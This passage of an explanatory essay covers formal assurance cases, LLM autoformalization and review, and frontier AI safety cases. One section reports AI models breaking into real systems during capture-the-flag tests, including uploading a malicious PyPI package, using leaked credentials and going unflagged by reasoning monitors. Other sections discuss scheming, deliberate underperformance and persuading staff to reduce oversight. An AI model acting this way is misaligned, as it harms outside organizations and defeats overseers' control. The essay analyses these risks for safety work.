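         for every b, if button(b) then works(b)
```

The formulas differ only for a press that has no emergency stop buttons.

| Press | Weak formula | Strong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, both working | True | True |
| Two buttons, one broken | False | False |
| No buttons | True | False |

If the engineers have to prove the claim, the weak formula is the dangerous one, because a solver would prove it immediately if the list of buttons were empty, just as PVS would prove that a system is safe if its list of hazards were empty. To prove the strong formula, the engineers would have to show that the press has a button.

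If the engineers use the claim as a premise, the strong formula is the dangerous one. Another part of the case might argue that an operator can stop the press in an emergency because the buttons work. That proof succeeds with the strong formula but fails with the weak one, which doesn't guarantee that a button exists.

Most claims in an assurance argument are both conclusions drawn from the evidence below them and premises for the argument above them. If a language model translates such a claim separately for each role, it might produce a weak formula for the first proof and a stronger one for the second. Both proofs would succeed, and together they would appear to show that an operator can stop a press that has no stop button. A solver could catch the mismatch by checking whether the first formula implies the second, but someone would have to run that check.

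Translating the weak formula back into English would not help much, because the natural paraphrase, "every emergency stop button works", is almost identical to the engineer's original sentence.

### Bracketing the intended meaning

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, avoid having to find one perfect formula. They look for formulas on either side of the intended meaning. A formula is sufficient if satisfying it guarantees that the sentence is true as intended, and necessary if the truth of the sentence guarantees the formula. Both conditions take account of the context, meaning background facts about the system:

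```
sufficient formula + context   implies   intended meaning
intended meaning   + context   implies   necessary formula
```

Engineers should prove the sufficient formula and rely only on the necessary one. For the press, they would prove that there is a button and that every button works, but the rest of the argument could assume only that if the press has any buttons, they all work. If the argument needs a stronger assumption, somebody has to settle what the claim means.

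The method finds these formulas as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate formulas for the sentence.
2. A solver groups the equivalent ones and orders the groups from strongest to weakest.
3. To find sufficient formulas, the search starts with the strongest candidates and moves towards weaker ones. Before each move, the solver works out which extra situations the weaker formula would allow, and a language model judges whether the sentence would still be true in those situations.
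4. To find necessary formulas, the search starts with the weakest candidates and moves towards stronger ones. A language model judges whether the sentence guarantees whatever each stronger formula adds.
5. Software combines the results into a formula for the situations that remain unclear.

In the press example, the unclear situation is a press with no buttons. The person confirming the translation can be asked whether such a press should count as satisfying the claim, and can answer without reading any logic. This addresses the worry about readers better than showing them the formula would.

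Acar and Goldweber, of Amazon Web Services (AWS), illustrate this ambiguity with a rule that all "methods" (the kinds of request a service accepts) must have logging enabled. The model wrote ten formulas, which fell into four groups. The four formulas in the largest group allowed a service with no methods configured, while the three in another group required at least one. AWS intended the stricter reading, so choosing the most common translation would have given the wrong answer.

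In another example, context changes the meaning of "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" by requiring two independent layers of protection. The candidates include certificates on both sides of the connection, alone or with either a signed token or a list of approved network addresses. Certificates with either addition are sufficient, but the sentence guarantees only the certificates. The remaining question is whether some other second layer would also be acceptable.

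### What still depends on the language model

A language model still makes the judgements in steps 3 and 4, but they are narrower than deciding whether a whole formula matches a sentence. Only wrongly accepting a move can make the result unsafe, because the engineers may then prove something too weak. If the model wrongly rejects a move, they have to prove something stricter than necessary. Acar and Goldweber used the theorem prover Lean to check their proof that the method is safe when every accepted judgement is correct, but they note that no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence.

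The researchers tested the method on 64 rules for configuring AWS services. For 44 of these, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert chose the correct formula, and the researchers deployed good and bad configurations to confirm what each rule allowed.

| How the formula was chosen | Matched the expert's | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | No formula accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
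| Ordering the candidates and judging each move | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the most common candidate | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Asking a model for the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Asking a model about each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is the most informative comparison because the same model made the judgements. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking smaller questions.

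In a larger test with 152 sentences, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices. There were probably more, since they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged. In ten other cases, the software treated the strongest candidates as sufficient without checking, and the researchers found by hand that no candidate was sufficient. They also checked 30 of the model's accepted judgements from the smaller study. A solver could decide 23 of them, and 22 of those were correct.

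These are good results, but the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, judged them and flagged suspicious choices. If it misread a sentence the same way each time, the formulas could all agree and still be wrong. Using a different model or a person for the judgements would reduce this risk.

AWS rules are unusually easy to formalize. AWS publishes the exact fields of every service, which gives the symbols fixed meanings, and researchers can test whether AWS accepts a configuration. A safety case has no such list to define "operator" or "sufficiently mitigated", and running the equipment can't settle what "acceptably safe" means.

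### Language models as reviewers

Language models can also review the English argument without translating it. *LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published GSN cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for instant messaging software. A fifth case provided an example of a human review.

The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its syntax is correct, whether it contains enough information to be understood, and whether it withstands criticism. The researchers used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

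The models gave the cases average ratings between 2.5 and 3.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 5 is completely flawed. Agreement on individual cases was close to chance, although the averages look fairly consistent. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and is 0 at chance level, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons.

One of the researchers then scored the reviews, again with 1 as the best score. Average scores for informativeness ranged from 2.65 to 3.65 with only a basic prompt, and improved to between 1.1 and 2.05 with step-by-step instructions and an example. Reviews from all four models sometimes contained invented details, such as references to nonexistent parts of the argument.

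DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the infusion pump case gave no support for its claim that "overinfusion" was mitigated, but a simple query for unsupported claims would find that too. Even when told to list all the duplicate labels in a case, the models sometimes missed some, but a short program can do this perfectly. Companies should leave such checks to ordinary software and use language models for problems that depend on meaning.

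The study's main limitation is that it had no list of the real errors in each case. Its scores show how useful the reviews seemed to one informed reader, but not how many errors the models missed. Today's models are also much more capable than these four, so the study is a poor guide to what automated review can now achieve.

### Whether automated review reaches informal fallacies

A language model can assess the content of an argument as well as its form, so it can in principle find informal fallacies that a prover accepts. A current model should easily detect the two meanings of "bank" in the Desert Bank program, and could probably find many of the irrelevant premises and ambiguous phrases that dominated the 2006 audit. It could also suggest the rules about conflicting labels that people have to write for Clarissa's solver.

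Finding a false premise can require knowledge of the world. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a six-person review that took about four person-months. One premise of the Google DeepMind case was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

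A prover would have accepted the premise. A language model could plausibly have suggested both counterexamples, because they are public and well known, but it could not have determined from the Nimrod safety case alone that the bay had no fire detection. Automated review should therefore detect many informal fallacies, but how well it can test the premises depends on which other records it has access to.

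The quality of model-generated objections, or defeaters, is hard to measure because experts disagree about what makes one good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyzed 171 model-generated defeaters for a car's cruise control and a protection system at the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where, and why. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters, they agreed 56% of the time, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance.

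Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the scores, using defeaters on which the experts had agreed. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.84 out of 1. The software could help sort a long list of objections, but it doesn't show which ones are right, because an objection can be specific, clearly located and well explained but still wrong.

A better test would use arguments with known informal fallacies and count the errors found and the false alarms. False alarms matter more with a language model than with a prover, because a language model can produce plausible objections indefinitely and somebody has to answer them.

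### The NASA examination

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman (2025) mainly criticize the lack of such tests. Of the fourteen works they found on the subject, seven proposed generating arguments, six generating defeaters and four formalizing parts of an argument, with some proposing more than one use.

Eight of the works reported a study of the method's effectiveness, and Graydon and Lehman found none of them convincing. Some studies quizzed a model about notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce human-written arguments or defeaters. In one of these, a model fully matched more than half the known defeaters for an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in such studies were small and came from papers published before the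 models' training cutoff, so the models may have been repeating their training data. A third group compared models or prompts with one another, which can identify the best one but not whether it is good enough.

Graydon and Lehman call for almost the same evidence as the 2015 survey did. In both cases, researchers had proposed a technology to fix human error without showing that it did so. Graydon and Lehman list fourteen open questions and call for experiments on the people who supervise the models, because checking a generated argument is a different task from writing one. They also want a fair comparison between the models and human reviewers who have a checklist of common patterns of objection, because the checklist might work as well as a model that has learned those patterns.

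Graydon and Lehman describe language models as systems that reproduce patterns without regard for truth. This seems too pessimistic about current models, but the demand for evidence doesn't depend on it. A model could write better arguments than most engineers and still make a system less safe if the engineers stopped looking for problems themselves. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that the savings will be large, since thinking takes much more effort than typing.

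### Coherent cases that nobody understands

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes between people producing good cases because they struggle and producing them despite struggling. Automation clearly helps with the second kind of struggle, which might include formatting diagrams or updating hundreds of references. For the first kind, it could remove the work that makes the case valuable, such as the translation that led Rushby to the stray paragraph on integrity levels.

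The larger worry is that a good safety case will no longer show that anybody understands the system. In the past, a team could hardly write one without learning a great deal about the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that generated documents may look coherent without supporting real human understanding, especially when people have to make decisions quickly. A theorem prover doesn't protect against this, because a generated argument can be valid and consistent even if nobody has read it.

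One proposal is that the decision-maker should write a separate statement of why their understanding is sufficient. In it, they would give evidence that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The plant manager, for instance, might have to predict which claims would lose their support if mechanics fitted a lighter cage.

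This response is sensible because it tests the person instead of the document. But a language model could also write the statement, so the evidence would have to come from questions the person answers without help. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken them yet.

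## Machine-readable safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the early work came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched what a first case might look like, without claiming it would be sufficient or sound. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

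Most of this work uses one of three arguments that a system is safe. In an inability argument, the system is not capable of causing a given harm, even without safeguards. In a control argument, safeguards stop it from causing the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the system could cause the harm but consistently behaves well.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, including several AISI researchers, worked out an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of the three kinds of argument. Their template is detailed enough to show what formalizing a frontier AI safety case would involve.

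### Proposals that need software

The cyber template is a diagram in the CAE notation with notes on each box, so people can use it without special software. Cârlan and colleagues went further and proposed dynamic safety cases, which software helps to revise as the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main ideas as "checkable safety arguments" and "safety performance indicators", which are live measurements linked to claims. For instance, a company might link the claim that its safeguards block requests for malware to the weekly share of such requests that get through. If the share rose above a limit, software would mark the claim for review.

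Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian science agency CSIRO, propose three connected tools. A Builder would help developers write the case and would update it after each round of design or testing. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use a Validator to check whether the case is complete and consistent and whether its evidence is authentic. A Registry would store approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

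A separate research program, guaranteed safe AI, requires much more: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model. David Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the term for AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" (quoted in Goemans et al.).

The radiotherapy project used a small model that covered relays, sensors and one private network. A model for a general-purpose AI would have to cover whatever the AI can affect, including people. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect formal methods to be hard to apply to neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software. Proofs are getting easier to produce as AI improves at mathematics, so modelling the world is probably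 the harder part.

### The cyber argument as a formula

The cyber template starts from risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, an AI system helps someone with no technical expertise find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Developers can't safely test this on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks meant to predict performance on the real task. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the system has to break into a practice target to find a hidden string of characters. If the system scores below a set limit, the developer concludes that it could not provide the help described in the risk model.

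One way to write this reasoning as a deductive argument is:

```
Premise 1 (the list of risk models is complete):
    for every r, if serious(r) then r is in risk_models

Premise 2 (the tasks stand for the real harm):
    for every r in risk_models,
        if enables(system, r)
        then full_score(system, r) >= limit(r)

Premise 3 (the tests drew out the system's full ability):
    for every r in risk_models,
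        full_score(system, r) <= test_score(system, r)

Premise 4 (the system scored below every limit):
    for every r in risk_models,
        test_score(system, r) < limit(r)

Conclusion:
    for every r, if serious(r) then not enables(system, r)
```

Here `full_score` is what the system would score with the best possible prompts, tools and extra training, and `test_score` is what it actually scored.

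The argument is valid. If the system enabled a serious attack, that attack would be on the list by Premise 1, and the system's full score would reach the limit by Premise 2. By Premise 3, the test score would be at least as high, which contradicts Premise 4. A theorem prover would confirm the argument's validity almost instantly but could not establish the first three premises.

| Premise | Who can check it | What software can still do |
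|---|---|---|
| 1. The list of risk models is complete | People only | Confirm that every risk model on the list has tests |
| 2. The tasks stand for the real harm | People only | Confirm that every risk model has tasks and a limit |
| 3. The tests drew out full ability | People only | Confirm that the developer attached a report on its methods, for the right version of the model |
| 4. The system scored below every limit | Software, if the records are accurate | Compare every score with its limit |

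Goemans and colleagues acknowledge ways that each of the first three premises could fail. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so developers might leave them off the list. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly on. A hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators and so get more out of the same model.

Software can help a little more with Premise 3 if the developer allows for a margin. Suppose a system scores 25% on a task with a limit of 40%. The argument holds if better prompts and tools would add less than 15 percentage points. A program could calculate this margin for hundreds of tests and list the narrowest first. People would still have to judge whether a determined attacker could add 5 points or 30.

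Writing out the premises also exposes a shortcut in the template, which asks developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models on the grounds that a system that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference is less reasonable for AI systems than for people, because AI abilities are often uneven. A model could be poor at writing phishing emails and excellent at finding flaws in code. A formal version would have to state the premise that systems that fail at the easy attacks also fail at the hard ones, and reviewers could then object to it.

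### Claims with nothing under them

The template leaves three side-claims as assumptions with no evidence. The first, that conventional and novel cyberattacks together cover all cyberattacks, is true by definition because "novel" here means "not conventional". The other two could easily be false. One is that the developer has identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and the other is that poor testing methods and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test might understate a system's ability.

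A query for unsupported claims would return all three without distinguishing between them. A theorem prover could settle the first, the only one that nobody would dispute.

The template's treatment of novel attacks is a better advertisement for formalization. Goemans and colleagues support the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence that the developer will watch for such attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the evidence is attached to the claim with no argument in between. The missing step would be something like this:

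```
if    monitors(developer) and revises_case(developer)
      and can_take_offline(developer)
then  no_risk_of_novel_attacks(system)
```

This rule is plainly false, since a developer that responds well to a new kind of attack has still been attacked. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that the harm could happen before anybody responds. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the developer would limit the damage. A simple syntax check would have reported the missing step, and whoever then wrote the rule would probably have seen the problem.

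### Tests that were not offline

Inability arguments about cyberattacks are becoming hard to make for the strongest models, because some of these models have broken into real companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, the kind of task the cyber template uses. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

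In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they had acted recklessly.

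A safety case for the tests might have contained this argument:

```
if    isolated(test_environment)
then  no action in the test affects outside systems
```

A prover would have accepted `isolated(test_environment)` as a premise, but it was false.

Software could have tested this false premise, unlike an incomplete list of risks. Before each exercise, a program could try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and cancel the exercise if it succeeded. The radiotherapy project's method uses a safety case that names the tool that has to check each claim, so a claim about isolation could have named such a program. Somebody would still have had to decide that isolation needed testing, and a failure to connect rules out only the routes the program tried.

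Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth. A second search started from about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. A safety case that cited the first search as proof that there were only three incidents would have been wrong for about a month, even if its logic had no errors.

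One of the safeguards was also weaker than it might have seemed. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, but these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has published several long arguments about the risks of its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organized much like a safety case. Its misalignment section has eight numbered claims, including Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is equivalent to hazard completeness.

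In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

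METR also reviewed two sections on the risk that AI will automate research and development. It found that the first, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one problem was that the section overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

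A theorem prover would probably have caught none of this. Overlooking partial automation is like omitting H3 from Rushby's control system. Weak evidence would appear in the proof as an ordinary premise. A program could compare a measurement with an early warning threshold, but people would first have to decide how much the models were speeding up research.

Formalization might have helped reviewers examine Claim 3, that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely". Its four subclaims each say that this is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", on different grounds such as experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. None of them establishes "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. If the same blind spot affected all four, together they would be little stronger as evidence than one. A deductive version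 would need a premise about their independence, which reviewers could then question.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

The Google DeepMind case reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* concerns scheming, meaning that an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its main step is short:

```
Premise 1:   if severe_harm then (stealth and awareness)
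Premise 2:   not stealth, or not awareness
Conclusion:  not severe_harm
```

"Stealth" means the ability to act covertly as well as the best humans can, and "awareness" means a basic understanding of the situation the AI is in. The argument is valid and needs only one half of Premise 2 to be true. The reviewers disputed Premise 1. A model with little awareness could still cause harm if people put the relevant information in its instructions, and a model without stealth could persuade staff to reduce oversight. They therefore recommended requiring evidence that the model lacks both abilities, although a prover could verify the argument with only one of these claims.

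Other faults would be easier for software to find. The top claim still contained the placeholders "AI model X in deployment Y". Steps had no side-claims, evidence was attached to claims without explaining why it supported them, and several doubts were still open. If the case were machine-readable, a program could flag all of these in seconds. It could also flag undefined terms, but not overly vague definitions.

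The diagram also did not match the text. Its claim was that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but the abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it, and the text covered only harm from scheming. A syntax check could not detect this mismatch, though a language model probably could.

The reviewers listed about twenty doubts about the argument's content, roughly half of which Google DeepMind had already raised. Most concerned facts about the world, such as whether people can keep up with reviewing AI-written code. The largest gap was probably that the tests mostly examined the model on its own. The reviewers describe a realistic deployment as having eleven components, including the model, its memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors. A model that fails a test of stealth might be harder to catch when other software splits its work into small, innocent-looking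 steps.

The reviewers also tried weighing the evidence with the confirmation measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in deployment. They reported no numbers in their main findings because the estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did this work found the process valuable but did not find its results directly useful.

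A formal definition could have helped the reviewers too. The case did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold, which included financial losses above $1 billion from a single incident. One of their two counterexamples, the Knight Capital error, is below half that threshold if the loss was close to the $460 million they give as a minimum. A program that compared each example with the definition would have flagged the mismatch. Their other counterexample, the CrowdStrike outage, exceeds the threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, so their objection still holds.

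### What machine-readable cases could add

The strongest argument for a machine-readable format is that it would save reviewers from hunting for missing information. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case say they found grounds for rejecting it very quickly, and that with closer contact they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing information before going further. A company could also check for missing information before sending out its case. The published cyber template would benefit too, because its text labels the claim about poor testing methods C8.1 in one place and C7.1, the label of a different claim, in another.

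Keeping evidence up to date is a bigger problem for AI than for a factory press. Lee and colleagues point out that developers keep changing models through retraining and access to new tools, and that a company using somebody else's model may not control when it changes. If each test result in a safety case recorded the model version it came from, software could apply a simple rule:

```
if    tested_version(e) is not deployed_version
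then  mark evidence e as stale
      and every claim that depends on e as unsupported
```

After an update, the developer would see at once which claims in the cyber argument needed new tests. Without such a rule, old scores could easily stay in the document, as the inspection of the old safety cage did in the press example.

The rule would miss changes outside the model. Better tools can make an unchanged model more capable, so a test result can become misleading with no new version to trigger the warning. An expiry date would help. Google DeepMind tests at regular intervals and assumes that if a model is below its alert threshold, no successor will exceed its danger threshold before the next round. The reviewers were concerned that developers are deliberately working to improve many of the abilities that the inability argument depends on the model lacking.

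The rule could also produce too many warnings. If a company updates its model every week, the rule marks all its evidence as stale each time, and engineers may start clearing the warnings without looking. Someone has to decide which results still apply after a small change and justify that decision in the safety case.

Regulators could also use a common format to compare companies. They could check which developers had tried extra training to draw out a model's full ability, or which had simply assumed that their list of risks was complete. This would be hard to do by reading several reports of more than a hundred pages each. But comparisons would be misleading if companies used the same words differently. Google DeepMind has described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Feakins and colleagues quote other researchers who define catastrophic harm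 as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. As in the Desert Bank example, two companies could both report no risk of severe harm and mean very different things.

A machine-readable format could make confidential evidence easier to handle. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that developers say when confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. A machine-readable case could label such evidence, which would let the public count the claims that depend on it.

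### How much confidence a long case can carry

The cyber template treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard, "no unacceptable risk", because they thought a numerical one would suggest a rigor that nobody can yet achieve. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried adding probabilities to a small part of the template.

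The part they studied has seven components, all of which have to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component. Both of the original Assurance 2.0 rules give this figure:

```
Product:        0.993 to the power 7   = about 0.95
Sum of doubts:  1 - (7 × 0.007)        = about 0.95
```

Bloomfield and Rushby have since withdrawn both rules for general use, but multiplying the probabilities is still valid here if the seven components are independent. With fifty components, each would need a probability of about 99.9%. That seems out of reach for claims like "the developer would notice a new kind of attack in time". Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that the requirement might be less strict if several different arguments supported the same claim.

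Barrett, Fox and colleagues also looked for a more repeatable source of probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, read each other's reasoning and then revise. They used language models in place of the experts, so that an outsider can rerun the process and read the reasoning behind each number. This improves on a number that one employee chose in private. But the estimates can still be wrong every time the process is run, and the models may share the same misconceptions.

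Overall, they think the numbers are hard to get right but that producing them can improve the safety case. They recommend that people outside the company look for flaws, and that somebody write standard guidelines for assessing confidence, since they knew of none for frontier AI.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues think the problem starts before anybody writes a claim. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that testing only confirms this. Many frontier AI safety cases instead start from a finished model and conclude that it is safe because tests revealed nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin with a systematic analysis of hazards and to cover the model from training through deployment to retirement.

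They also object to inconsistent definitions of a hazard. They ask whether a model pursuing the wrong goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. Writing a formal case would require developers to answer, because `hazard(h)` has to be true or false, but it would not help them choose a good answer.

This criticism is mostly fair, though it understates one difficulty. An engine designer knows what each part is for, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on testing the finished product than those for engines do. Even so, developers choose what data to train on and what behavior to reward, and a safety case could explain those choices.

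Machine-readable safety cases can contain only the records that people create. A dynamic safety case that updates itself from test scores would be faster than a paper one, but, like the paper one, it would lack the decisions made during training if nobody had recorded them. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided, much as the Nimrod's did. Automatic updates could make this worse by making a neglected case look current.

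### Whether decision-makers understand the case

Automatic updates also mean that a case can change without anyone thinking it through. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to give a personal statement on four subjects: the decision, why they framed it that way, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. Decision-makers would have to show five abilities for each subject, such as predicting and challenging, which makes twenty combinations to test.

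The person's statement builds on a shared document that justifies the understanding. This document covers whether the argument is coherent, rests on facts and agrees with other sources. It also lists "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the purpose. In the cyber argument, one example might be treating a system's full ability as a single score.

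In Barrett and colleagues' trial, the fictional robotics company wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company planned to rely on taking the agent offline if it started scheming. One challenge to this plan was that the agent's code might already be in robots the company had shipped, and shutting down the agent would not fix those robots. Barrett and colleagues found that such challenges led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument.

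The statement is itself a small assurance case, so a program could check that all twenty combinations have an entry, but it could not check whether the answers are good.

### What the rules require

No law, code of practice or developer's framework appears to require a machine-readable safety argument for frontier AI, although the rules are changing quickly and nobody seems to have published a survey of them on this point. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues found that frontier AI had no established equivalent to the 1992 British regulations that require a safety case for offshore energy, or to the international standard that sets out what car developers have to do.

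Companies' own policies are the nearest thing to a requirement. Anthropic wrote its 2025 pilot report as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. It has since published longer risk reports. These are prose documents with numbered claims. Google DeepMind's policy includes safety cases, but the outside reviewers could not tell whether its safety case on scheming had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research.

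A regulator could require a standard format without requiring formal logic, which would be much cheaper for companies. The regulator would still need to define terms such as "severe harm" itself and have people check that the documents attached to each claim support it.
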